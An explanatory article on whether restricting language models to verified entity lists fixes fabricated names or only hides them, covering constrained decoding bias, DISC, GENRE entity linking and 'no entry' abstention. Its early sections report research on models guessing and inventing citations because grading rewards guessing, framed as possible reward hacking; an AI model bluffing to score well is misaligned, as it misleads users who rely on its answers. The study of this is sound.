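# Does restricting a language model to verified entities fix fabrication or only hide it?

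## What fabrication is and what would count as fixing it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes name things that do not exist. A student who asks for sources may get a paper that nobody wrote, a lawyer may get a case that no court decided, and a programmer may get a call to a function that the library lacks. Some remedies restrict the output to verified entities, such as the products in a shop's catalog or the articles in an encyclopedia. Such a system can stop naming nonexistent things altogether, but its answers may still be wrong.

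### How a model produces a name

Given the text so far, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or piece of a word. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai, describes a basic chatbot as this predictor applied repeatedly. The probability of a name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

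Nothing in that loop looks the name up. A string of words can score well because each word often follows the previous ones in names of that sort. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's own doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title that reads like a dissertation in the field. DeepSeek's answer was "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning".

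Fabrication means naming an entity that does not exist. A wrong-but-real reference names an entity that exists but is not the right answer or does not support the claim attached to it. In the lecture notes, Claude Sonnet 4 made both errors when asked "What does PGGB stand for?" It offered "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which does not exist, and "Pacific Gas and Electric Company", a real utility with different initials. (One correct expansion is the Production Guild of Great Britain.) A system can also abstain, by declining to answer or by saying that nothing on its list fits.

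The usual word, "hallucination", doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a taxonomy and models for detecting each type, separates a "fabricated entity" from a "factual recall error", such as listing TF-IDF, a real formula for weighting words, among pretrained language models. Other researchers classify errors differently, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that only 35% of recent papers on the subject define hallucination as confident incorrectness. A reported fall in "hallucinations" can therefore mean different things in different papers.

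Some cases are borderline. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, treats a real paper cited with the wrong year or venue as a real citation with an error. A real title paired with another paper's authors counts as a fabrication, because no such work exists.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace wrong answers both to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a large corpus, and to the later training and grading that turn it into a product. Their successor paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), restates the argument and adds experiments.

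The pretraining half is a theorem. Take a set of plausible statements and divide it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Make a test of which half is valid statements and half is errors picked at random, and use the model as the judge: a statement passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of false statements among those the model generates, and err_iiv is the share it misjudges on the is-it-valid test. δ measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability the model places on the statements above the threshold and the probability the training data place on them. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. |V|/|E| is also small for birthdays, since there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. The lower bound on err is therefore roughly twice err_iiv. Where the data hold no pattern, as with an obscure person's birthday, the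 model's judgments are close to chance, so err_iiv is near one half and the bound approaches 1.

The proof assumes error-free training text, so falsehoods in the corpus cannot be the whole explanation. It also gives a rule of thumb. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very poorly.

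Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that references to published work fit the rule of thumb badly. Authors and journals mention a paper many times, so few references should appear only once, yet invented references are among the most prominent cases of fabrication. The researchers suggest the reason is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If that is right, a list of verified titles supplies a reliable record that the model lacks.

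The second half of the account is about grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but if each error loses a point, GPT-5-mini ranks first, with −4.8 points per hundred questions against −56.2. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself. If an error loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1+L), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three.

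*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) gives a different explanation. It drops the calibration assumption, which requires a model to leave some probability for facts it has never seen. Instead, it assumes a closed world and derives the errors from limited storage for distinguishing members of a set from non-members.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, conjecture that models cannot separate their own right answers from their wrong ones. If so, better grading alone would reduce errors only by sacrificing many right answers. In their simulation, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. An experiment in the *Nature* paper found a similar tradeoff. When Gemini 3 Pro had to abstain whenever two of its answers disagreed, its errors fell, but its accuracy dropped from 71% to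 61%. Abstaining was still worthwhile with a penalty of one point per error. Yona and colleagues would rather have models keep the doubtful answers and mark them as doubtful.

Naboulsi tested the incentive idea with 900 questions on twelve openly available model versions from successive stages of training. Among versions past the pretraining stage, asking for citations raised the estimated share of answers containing a fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. Asking for an equally long answer, with no mention of sources, gave 45%. Fabrication also rose steeply from pretrained to finished models, though part of that gap arises because pretrained models rarely cite anything. A steeper rise on obscure but real works would have tied the increase to incentives, but Naboulsi did not find one. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", since models simply obeying the request for sources could explain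 the same results. The grading half of the account therefore has weaker support than the theorem. It fits what models do, but nobody in these studies changed the reward during training to see whether that affected fabrication.

### Where a restriction can act

Designers can restrict a system at four points.

- During generation, constrained decoding sets to zero the probability of every token that would lead off the allowed list, the fixed set of verified entities that the system may output.
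- Entity linking matches a name in a text to its entry in a knowledge base, so that the result is an entry and no longer just a string of words.
- Retrieval from a closed collection fetches candidate documents or items first and confines the answer to them.
- A check afterwards looks up each finished name and removes, replaces or flags the ones it cannot find.

### Three standards for "fixed"

A developer who reports that restricting a model to verified entities has fixed fabrication could be using any of three standards. Under the existence standard, everything the system names must exist. Under the correctness standard, the answer must be right, and any source cited for a claim must support it. Under the tendency standard, the underlying model must be less likely than before to make claims it has no information to support, even when the restriction is removed.

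Existence is the easiest standard to meet. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, reported that the three restricted systems they built made no recommendations outside the catalog. But restriction does not ensure correctness. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) uses the same kind of restriction and notes that it "does not guarantee recommendation relevance".

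The tendency standard depends on the model's weights, the numbers that turn a text into probabilities for the next token. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Constrained decoding alters the probabilities after the weights have produced them, a check afterwards handles finished text, and retrieval changes the model's input. None of these changes the weights, so without the restriction the same question yields the same probabilities as before. A restriction that acts only at output therefore cannot meet the tendency standard, however well it meets the other two. Yona and colleagues raise a related worry about search tools, that a low error rate may reflect good retrieval and reveal little about the model's ability to recognize its own limits.

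Training under a restriction changes the model's weights and might reduce its tendency to fabricate, but there is reason for doubt. In one of their systems, Liao and colleagues also applied the restriction during training, by comparing the right token in a product title only with other tokens that the catalog allows. The calculation leaves out forbidden tokens, so this part of the training never directly makes them less likely.

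*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives the same arithmetic for programs that learn to play a strategy game. In its example, four moves have equal scores and training reinforces one of them. Without a mask, the update pushes the scores of the other three down by 0.25 each. If a mask forbids one of those three, the update leaves its score unchanged and pushes the other two down by 0.33 each.

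They then switched the mask off in trained agents. Average reward fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the two largest. The agents selected invalid units between 64 and 165 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps. Game agents are only an analogy for language models, whose shared weights might carry some of what they learn over to forbidden tokens. But given this result, we can't assume that a model trained behind a filter has learned the filter's rules.

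Training can also target the tendency to fabricate. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), models earned a reward for saying "I don't know" when uncertain. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### The unrestricted rerun

Testing a model against the tendency standard requires switching the mask off. In this unrestricted rerun, the tester asks the same model the same questions without the restriction, sorts the answers into correct ones, fabrications, wrong-but-real references and abstentions, and compares the counts with those of the original model. If the system only filters output, the old error rates will return, apart from random variation. If the model was trained under a restriction, the tester can find out whether those rates return only by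 doing the rerun.

The wording of the questions has to stay fixed, because it can affect the results more than anything else. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions in their ordinary form, but only 1.5% when Kalai and colleagues added an instruction to make a best guess, with no change to its weights. The test set should also include questions that have no right answer. A third of Naboulsi's questions concern works that do not exist, which Naboulsi confirmed by searching several databases for near matches. Abstention is the only good response to these questions, so they measure the tendency to fabricate more directly than questions a model can get right by guessing.

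### An invented example with 100 questions

In a hypothetical example, an unrestricted model answers 100 questions that each ask for one name. It gets 50 right, fabricates a name for 30, and gives a real but wrong name for 20. Three developers then each restrict the same model in a different way, and each restriction changes only the 30 fabricated answers.

| System | Correct | Fabrications | Wrong-but-real | Abstentions |
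|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted model | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| System A | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| System B | 50 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| System C | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

In system A, the right name was on the allowed list every time and the model ranked it above every other permitted name, so it output the right name once the restriction blocked the invented one. System B can report that nothing fits, and did so 30 times. System C must output a name from the list, and 30 times the most probable permitted name was wrong.

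A developer could advertise any of the three systems as having zero fabrications. Accuracy distinguishes A from the other two, but it is 50% for both B and C, even though B gives 20 wrong answers and C gives 50. If each error subtracts a point, A scores 60, B scores 30, and C scores 0, the same as the unrestricted model. C makes as many errors as the unrestricted model, but they are harder to catch. Looking up every name in the answers would reveal 30 of the unrestricted model's 50 errors but none of C's.

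Real systems mix these outcomes. If 10 of the 30 fabrications became correct answers, 12 became abstentions and 8 became wrong answers that name real entities, the totals would be 60 correct, 12 abstentions and 28 errors. The example also makes restriction look better by assuming that the other 70 answers stay the same. An allowed list with gaps can block a right answer that the model would otherwise have given.

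Rerunning A, B or C without restrictions gives 50, 30 and 20 again, because all three use the original weights. Suppose a fourth developer retrains the model to decline more often and adds no filter. The resulting system, D, gets 50 right, fabricates 5, gives 20 wrong-but-real answers and abstains on 25. D fails the existence standard, which A, B and C pass, but it is the only one of the four whose model has become less likely to fabricate.

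## A shop assistant that may name only products in stock

In the example with 100 questions, system C had to output whichever name on its list the model ranked highest. Real systems usually apply the list one token at a time, which can miss the highest-ranked name. In *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, Ye, Lin and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a small shop. A user asks for soccer shoes, and the assistant may recommend only the three items in the catalog, which are "soccer gloves", "used shirts" and "used soccer shoes".

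### The prefix tree and the mask

A prefix tree stores the allowed list as branching paths, each spelling out one entry. If each word is one token, the shop's tree starts with two branches, "soccer" and "used". After "soccer" the only branch is "gloves". After "used" there are two, "shirts" and "soccer", and after "used soccer" the only branch is "shoes".

At each step of generation, the system finds its place in the tree and sets the probability of every token without a branch there to zero. It then renormalizes the remaining probabilities, dividing each by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.

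In the example, the model gives "soccer" a probability of 0.6 as the first word and "used" 0.4. The tree has branches for both, so the mask changes nothing. If the system picks "soccer", the model then gives "shoes" 0.9 and "gloves" 0.1, but the shop has no product called "soccer shoes". The mask removes "shoes", and renormalization raises "gloves" from 0.1 to 1. The probability of "soccer gloves" therefore rises from 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 to 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

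The path to the used shoes gains much less. The model gives "soccer" a probability of 0.9 after "used", and "shoes" 0.9 after "used soccer", so the unrestricted probability is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324. The mask acts only at the last word, where it removes "gloves", and the probability rises to 0.4 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.36. Gloves are now the most likely recommendation, although the customer asked for shoes. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would recommend them every time.

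### Feasible mass

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give formulas for each step. Let h be the prompt plus the text so far, and p(z | h) the model's probability for the next token z. The feasible mass α(h) is the share of probability that the model gave to allowed tokens before the mask removed the others:

α(h) = sum of p(a | h) over all allowed tokens a

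The masked distribution q is then

q(z | h) = p(z | h) / α(h) if z is allowed, and 0 otherwise

Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion at a step by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q. This is the average, over tokens drawn from q, of the logarithm of q/p, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. Renormalization multiplies every surviving token by the same factor, 1/α(h), so the average is simple:

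distortion = KL(q ‖ p) = −log α(h)

After "soccer", the feasible mass is 0.1 and the distortion is 2.30 (in natural logarithms). After "used soccer", the feasible mass is 0.9 and the distortion is 0.11.

Masking divides the original probability of a whole name by the product of the feasible masses along its path. That product is 0.1 for "soccer gloves", 0.9 for "used soccer shoes" and 1 for "used shirts". The ranking changes because these divisors differ. If the product were the same for every path, however small, masking would preserve the model's original ranking.

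### Masking compared with conditioning on the list

The system could instead condition on the list. It would take the model's probabilities for complete names, discard those for names not in stock, and divide the remaining probabilities by their total. This would raise the probability of every product in stock by the same factor, so their order would stay the same.

The calculation needs the probability of "used shirts", which can be inferred from the other numbers. "Soccer" has probability 0.9 after "used", both before and after masking, which leaves 0.1 for "shirts", so "used shirts" has probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The three products have a total probability of 0.06 + 0.324 + 0.04 = 0.424, so conditioning multiplies each product's probability by 1/0.424, or about 2.36.

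| Output | In stock | Unrestricted | Masked | Conditioned on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soccer shoes | no | 54.0% | 0% | 0% |
| used soccer gloves | no | 3.6% | 0% | 0% |
| used soccer shoes | yes | 32.4% | 36.0% | 76.4% |
| soccer gloves | yes | 6.0% | 60.0% | 14.2% |
| used shirts | yes | 4.0% | 4.0% | 9.4% |

In 1,000 unrestricted answers, about 576 would name a product that the shop does not have. Masking turns 36 of those into used soccer shoes, the right product, and 540 into gloves, which are real but wrong. This happens even though the model gave the shoes more than five times the probability of the gloves.

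This happens because the mask allows any token that can still lead to a product in stock, however unlikely the model is to finish that product's name. It allows "soccer" because gloves are in stock, even though the model's probability for "soccer" came mostly from shoes.

The same thing can happen when the model has no preferences. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers strings of five binary digits and allows only 00000 and the sixteen strings that start with 1. A model that picks each digit at random should output each of these 17 strings equally often. Under a mask it outputs 00000 half the time, because half of its first digits are 0 and only one allowed string starts with 0.

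Ye and colleagues prove a lower bound on how large the gap can be. Let p_b be the probability that the unrestricted model gives to everything off the list. For any value of p_b, there is a model and a list for which

KL(conditioned ‖ masked) ≥ Ω(ln(1/(1 − p_b)))

where Ω means "at least, up to a constant factor". Their proof uses three permitted names of two tokens each. The model puts nearly all of p_b on a name that is off the list, and the only permitted name with the same first token is almost impossible. If p_b is 0.9, masking outputs that near-impossible name 90% of the time, while conditioning almost never does.

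The theorem shows that bad cases exist for every p_b, not that every model and list is such a case, so Ye and colleagues overstate the result when they call the bias "universal". In the shop, p_b is 0.576 and ln(1/(1 − p_b)) is 0.86, but the actual divergence is about 0.45. It would be zero if the model put 90% of its probability on first words that no product has and every continuation of the other first words were in stock, because masking and conditioning would then give the same result.

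### Drawing again

With three products, the shop could have the model score each full name. That becomes impractical with millions of entries, so Ye and colleagues propose DISC (Dynamic Importance Sampling for Constrained Decoding), which uses the masked procedure but rejects some of its results. Importance sampling corrects for biased sampling by weighting each draw.

DISC generates a name under the mask and multiplies the feasible masses from each step. It accepts the name with a probability equal to that product, and otherwise starts again. In the shop, it accepts gloves one time in ten, used soccer shoes nine times in ten and used shirts always. A draw therefore produces accepted gloves with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, accepted used soccer shoes with probability 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.324, and accepted used shirts with probability 0.04. These are the model's original probabilities, so the accepted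 names follow the conditioned distribution exactly.

A draw succeeds with probability 0.424, so the shop would need about 2.4 draws on average. In practice, DISC stops after a set number of rejections, K. It then draws K new names and picks one with probability proportional to its feasible masses multiplied together. With K = 4, the shop would reach this fallback about 11% of the time. The fallback is only approximately correct, but the error shrinks to zero as K grows.

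Ye and colleagues tested DISC on lists of 4.6 to 5.9 million entries. Entity disambiguation means finding the Wikipedia page that a name in a text refers to, and document retrieval means finding the pages relevant to a query. For these two tasks, they used models from GENRE, an earlier system trained to output Wikipedia titles. For entity retrieval and fact checking, they used Llama 3.2 3B, a small general-purpose model, with three examples in the prompt. The tasks use different measures, but higher is always better.

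| Task | Unrestricted | Masked | DISC, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity disambiguation, first model | 0.764 | 0.768 | 0.800 |
| Entity disambiguation, second model | 0.751 | 0.776 | 0.789 |
| Document retrieval | 0.588 | 0.616 | 0.640 |
| Entity retrieval | 0.340 | 0.600 | 0.735 |
| Fact checking | 0.160 | 0.271 | 0.295 |

Masking alone helped the specially trained models only a little, probably because they had already learned what titles look like. It helped Llama much more. Some of that gain may come from correcting the wording of titles. For a question about Angola's foreign policy, a model can generate a title that describes the right page but doesn't match its actual title, "Foreign relations of Angola".

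DISC improved on masking in every row, but beam search, a simpler technique, did at least as well in one comparison. It keeps several partial names and compares them as they grow. With the second disambiguation model, keeping two partial names raised the score from 0.776 to 0.807, whereas DISC with up to four draws reached 0.789. In the shop example, if beam search compares the original probabilities without renormalizing, "used soccer" at 0.36 stays ahead of "soccer gloves" at 0.06, so the search picks the used shoes.

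DISC can be fast because Ye and colleagues also replaced the prefix tree. Their version stores the list as a sorted array on the graphics processor and checks only the model's 50 most probable tokens at each step. With K = 4, DISC took 77 seconds on entity retrieval, compared with 172 for masking with a conventional prefix tree. On fact checking it was slower, taking 305 seconds compared with 235.

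### Looking ahead

Instead of rejecting bad draws, a system can try to avoid them. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, point out that exact conditioning requires weighting each candidate token by the probability that the model will go on to complete a valid output:

p(z | h, list) ∝ p(z | h) × P(the finished output is on the list | h, z)

In the shop, an output that starts with "soccer" has a 0.1 probability of naming a product in stock, and one that starts with "used" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.91. The weights for the first word are therefore 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for "soccer" and 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.364 for "used". After renormalization, the system picks "used" 86% of the time instead of 40%.

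Computing the second factor exactly would mean following every possible continuation, so two methods from 2026 estimate it. Both target grammars and data formats more than lists of names. In SHIM, Özgü and colleagues draw 1,000 unrestricted outputs from the model, record whether each one is valid, and train a small predictor on the results. The predictor uses the candidate token and information that the masking software already keeps about its position in the grammar. On 14 grammars for logical formulas, SHIM's distribution was on average four to five times closer to the conditioned one than masking's was, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. They tried only four examples of text-to-SQL, where the model writes database queries, and plain masking came closest on one of them.

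Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler sequence model, to imitate the language model. This lets them calculate how likely the imitation is to finish with a valid output from any point. They combine this with sequential Monte Carlo, which generates several outputs in parallel, repeatedly copying the promising ones and dropping the others. Their method ran 3.1 to 10.2 times slower than unrestricted generation, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model.

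Neither method changes the language model, so in the shop "soccer shoes" would return to 54% as soon as someone removed the restriction.

### Writing a draft first

In Reddy and colleagues' draft-conditioned constrained decoding, the model first drafts an answer without the mask. The system then adds this draft to the prompt and generates the final answer under the mask. The allowed tokens stay the same, but the draft makes some of them more probable, which raises the feasible mass. A shop assistant whose draft recommended a used pair of soccer shoes would be more likely to start the product name with "used".

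Their experiments restrict format rather than names, and most require answers in JSON, a data format with braces and named fields. One example asks for x in 3(2x − 1) = 81. Under the mask alone, the model put 27 in the answer field, which is the value of 2x − 1. With a draft, it put the correct answer, 14. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, drafting raised accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters and from 86.4% to 95.2% for one with 14 billion.

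Part of the gain comes from writing more text. On MATH500, a harder set, drafting raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 15.0% to 38.2%. When Reddy and colleagues gave both methods the same total of 600 tokens, the scores were 14.0% and 17.4%.

The quality of the draft also limits the result. On MATH500, the final answer was right for 73% to 84% of correct drafts, depending on the model, but for only 0.2% to 3.3% of wrong ones. A shop assistant could have the same problem, because if the draft recommends a product the shop does not sell, the second pass still has to turn it into something from the catalog.

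### When a mask recovers the right answer

Reddy and colleagues blame masking for much of the accuracy that models lose when they must follow a strict format. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, a paper from October 2026, argue that most of the loss comes from differences in prompts and output formats. They also prove that a mask cannot lower the chance of a right answer under certain conditions. The prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer must stay the same, and the right answer must be on the allowed list. Then

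Q(right answer) = P(right answer) / Z

where P and Q are the probabilities before and after masking, and Z is the product of the feasible masses along the right answer's path. Z is at most 1, so Q is at least as large as P.

This is compatible with the soccer example, where masking raises the probability of the used shoes from 32.4% to 36.0%. Masking therefore helps by the standard of Nguyen and colleagues, who compare it with no restriction. Ye and colleagues compare it with conditioning, which would have raised the probability to 76.4%.

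In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, a mask sometimes turned a wrong answer into a right one. In one task, the model had to give the last letters of four names. For "Selina Tasha Jarrod Maddy", a model correctly listed a, a, d and y, but then wrote "aaday". When the mask allowed only answers of exactly four letters, the model wrote "aady". Another answer changed from "H E N E" to "hene". The four-letter rule raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on this task from 53.6% to 71.0%, the largest gain in the study from a rule about which answers are valid. Enforcing the JSON format without the four-letter rule left accuracy at 53.6%.

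In these cases the model had already worked out the answer and made a mistake writing it down. The mask could help because the mistake broke the rule, but it would not have caught "aadd", which also has four letters.

The figures that Reddy and colleagues report give some support to each side. On MATH500, their 14-billion-parameter model got 76.0% right with a plain prompt, 70.8% when the prompt described the required format, and 47.6% when a mask also enforced it. The 70.8% includes right answers in the wrong format. If only correctly formatted answers count, the format prompt without the mask scored 47.0%, so the mask did no harm by that measure. On GSM8K, however, the same model fell from 91.1% to 86.4% under the mask by the same measure. The mask in these tests also covered the reasoning steps, where the proof by Nguyen and colleagues gives no guarantee. An assistant that reasons freely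 and applies the mask only to the product name is closer to the conditions of the proof.

The wording of the list can also affect accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to classify film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative", but blocked both words and allowed ten substitutes, such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. A catalog that uses unfamiliar names for familiar products could cause similar errors, even if the model knows which product fits.

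### Errors that better sampling cannot repair

DISC and the lookahead methods correct a sampling fault by bringing the output closer to the model's own ranking of the permitted names. They cannot help if the wanted item is missing from the list. Suppose a customer asks the same shop for a tennis racket, and the model gives the three products a combined probability of 0.0002. Conditioning scales that up to 100%, and the customer gets a recommendation for gloves, shirts or shoes. DISC would reject about 5,000 draws for each one it accepted, but after K rejections its fallback picks a product anyway. Checking only the 50 most probable tokens may also turn up none that begins the name of a product in stock.

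The shop could add an entry such as "nothing in stock fits" to let the model abstain, but the model would still have to give that entry more probability than it gives the products. Another option is to decline whenever the feasible mass is very low. Reddy and colleagues found that the logarithm of feasible mass, summed over the steps, had a correlation of 0.71 across drafts with whether the final answer was right. But choosing among five drafts by feasible mass worked less well than taking a majority vote (35.2% against 39.4% on one model). Low feasible mass can also mean either that the right item is missing or only that the model would have used different words for it.

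Better sampling also cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. Three chatbots invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation. Restricting them to a list of all real dissertations would have prevented the invented titles, but a model that did not know the right title would still have had to guess from the list, and conditioning would have reproduced that guess.

The experiments suggest that many of the remaining errors are of this kind. On entity disambiguation, the first model scored 0.797 under DISC with K = 2 and 0.800 with K = 4, so further draws hardly helped. Every remaining wrong answer was the title of a real Wikipedia page. Dang and colleagues found something similar when models had to call software functions. With 16 parallel outputs, their lookahead method chose the right function and arguments 71.6% of the time, compared with 69.7% for masking with the same resampling. All of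 its calls followed the required format, but more than a quarter were wrong.

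## Linking names in a text to Wikipedia entries and medical codes

In a soccer match report, "England" usually means the England national football team, but Wikipedia also has an article on the country. An entity linking system has to use context to pick the right entry for each such name, or mention. *Select, Don't Train* (Polat, Daza and colleagues, 2026) reports several cases in which GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, linked "England" to the country even though the text clearly described a match and the team was among its options.

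Looking up the answer would not reveal this mistake, because both articles exist. But entity linking is useful for studying such errors, because the knowledge base lists the entries that exist and annotators have marked the right one for each mention. Researchers can therefore count fabricated references separately from real but incorrect ones.

### GENRE and its six million titles

Most earlier linkers represented each entry as a list of numbers and picked the entry whose numbers best matched those of the mention. GENRE, introduced in *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020), instead generates the title of the Wikipedia article token by token. De Cao and colleagues started with BART, a pretrained language model, and trained it on 9 million Wikipedia mentions, each linked to the correct article, and then on a smaller set of news stories. A prefix tree of about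 six million titles, roughly 600 megabytes in size, restricts the output to titles that exist.

GENRE combines this tree with beam search and does not renormalize the probabilities after masking. In the soccer shop, this was the method that kept "used soccer" ahead of "soccer gloves". De Cao and colleagues tried both methods and found that not renormalizing worked better.

They also measured how much the restrictions contribute. For each mention, the full system chooses from a candidate set, a short list of articles that the name might refer to, rather than from all of Wikipedia. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the system's answers that are right) with recall (the share of right answers that the system finds). If a system gives exactly one answer per mention, all three numbers equal the share of mentions it gets right.

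| Allowed output | Average of six datasets | MSNBC news | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any text | 79.6 | 80.0 | 81.1 |
| Any Wikipedia title | 85.1 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Titles in the candidate set | 88.8 | 94.3 | 87.4 |

Together, the two restrictions add 9.2 points on average. Requiring a real title accounts for 5.5 points, or 60%, and the candidate sets account for the other 3.7. The split varies, and on the MSNBC news stories the candidate sets contribute slightly more than half. Candidate sets also supply information about what a name can mean, so only the 5.5 points measure the benefit of ruling out titles that don't exist.

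GENRE gets about 20 of every 100 mentions wrong when it can generate any text. With the title constraint, it gets about 15 wrong, and all 15 wrong answers are real articles. We can't tell from the scores how many of the original 20 were invented titles. If the constraint changed only invented titles, it must have turned at least a quarter of them into right answers.

Ye and colleagues measured smaller gains when they masked GENRE models without beam search. Part of GENRE's benefit may therefore come from combining the constraint with a search that can drop a bad first word.

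An allowed list of titles is also easy to update. De Cao and colleagues added the titles of 50 Wikipedia articles from 2020, after GENRE's training data ended. Without retraining, GENRE correctly linked 33 of 50 mentions of these articles, including all 19 that matched the title exactly but only 14 of the other 31.

### Two successors

*GenIE* (Josifoski, De Cao and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach from names to facts. Its model reads a text and writes out facts in three parts, such as "Mick Jagger, member of, The Rolling Stones". The constraint limits the model to 5.9 million entities and 857 relations. It raised F1 from 66.2 to 68.9 and precision from 65.3% to 68.0%. Nearly a third of the facts were still wrong, although each used only valid entities and relations.

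*Multilingual Autoregressive Entity Linking* (De Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents a version of GENRE for more than 100 languages. The model's list covers about 20 million entities under 89 million names, but the prefix tree takes up only 2.2 gigabytes.

The scores for GENRE and GenIE cover only entities that are in the knowledge base. One standard benchmark test of multilingual GENRE also leaves out mentions with no entry. So these results cannot show what happens when the allowed list lacks the right answer.

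### Names with no entry

A linker that always outputs its highest-scoring entry will link every name to something. *Combining Knowledge Graphs and NLP to Analyze Instant Messaging Data* (2025) gives an example from software for criminal investigations. The chats mention "steve brown", "steve" and "Tom", who have no entry in the knowledge base, and the linker attaches all three names to the wrong entries. Such a mistake could connect an uninvolved person to a case.

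The software therefore uses a classifier to estimate the probability that the top entry is right. If the probability is too low, it labels the mention NIL, the usual term for "no entry". It then groups the unlinked names, treating "steve brown" and "steve" as one unknown person and "Tom" as another.

This is an example of a score threshold. Raising it removes more wrong links but also more right ones. *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (2025) describes another method, which makes NIL one of the candidates so that it competes with the real entries. The paper also notes that researchers have paid little attention to the problem.

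With language models, a search usually fetches a few candidate entries first, and the prompt then asks the model to choose one or to answer that none fits. The right entry can be missing from the candidates because the knowledge base doesn't have it or because the search failed to find it.

### Tests of the "no entry" option

Polat and colleagues tested what happens when the search fails by giving language models 16 candidates per mention and telling them to answer "None of the candidates" if nothing clearly matched. *It's All About the Confidence* (Santini, van Erp and Alam, 2026) studies mentions that have no entry, which are common in old newspapers and music magazines.

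In the table below, precision is the share of "no entry" answers that were right. Recall is the share of mentions with no right option that the system answered with "no entry". The system linked the rest of those mentions to real but wrong entries. For the historical texts, the column for missing entries covers all languages in the dataset.

| Test | Language model | Right entry missing | Precision | Recall |
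|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine datasets, keyword search (Polat and colleagues) | GPT-5.4-mini | 9.6% | 75% | 45% |
| Nine datasets, trained search (Polat and colleagues) | GPT-5.4-mini | 4.9% | 59% | 35% |
| Nine datasets, trained search (Polat and colleagues) | Mistral Small 24B | 4.9% | 54% | 8% |
| English newspapers (Santini and colleagues) | Mistral Small 24B | 26.0% | 70% | 80% |
| French newspapers (Santini and colleagues) | Mistral Small 24B | 43.4% | 84% | 56% |
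| Swedish newspapers (Santini and colleagues) | Gemma 3 27B | 43.4% | 68% | 18% |
| English classical commentaries (Santini and colleagues) | Mistral Small 24B | 2.4% | 10% | 22% |

When keyword search didn't return the right entry, GPT-5.4-mini declined to choose less than half the time, so it chose a wrong entry for about 5% of all mentions in the test. A trained search tool missed fewer entries, but the model's recall fell to 35%. Polat and colleagues observe that this tool's candidates resemble each other more closely, which makes choosing harder. For a mention of "Asian Cup" that meant the 1996 tournament, the model picked the article on the competition in general, although the right article was on the list.

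The scoring rule affects how useful the "none" option appears. GPT-5.4-mini with keyword search scored 86.3 under the usual rule, which counts every "none" answer as an error. The same answers scored 90.7 when Polat and colleagues gave credit for correct "none" answers. The usual grading makes abstention look worse than it is, as Kalai and colleagues found for factual questions.

Mistral Small 24B had a recall of 8% in one test and 80% in another, but the tests used different texts and instructions. Polat and colleagues used a single prompt to ask for a choice between the candidates and "none". For the English newspapers, Santini and colleagues first asked whether any candidate matched, then asked for a choice only if the answer was yes. They found that a single prompt biased models towards picking a candidate.

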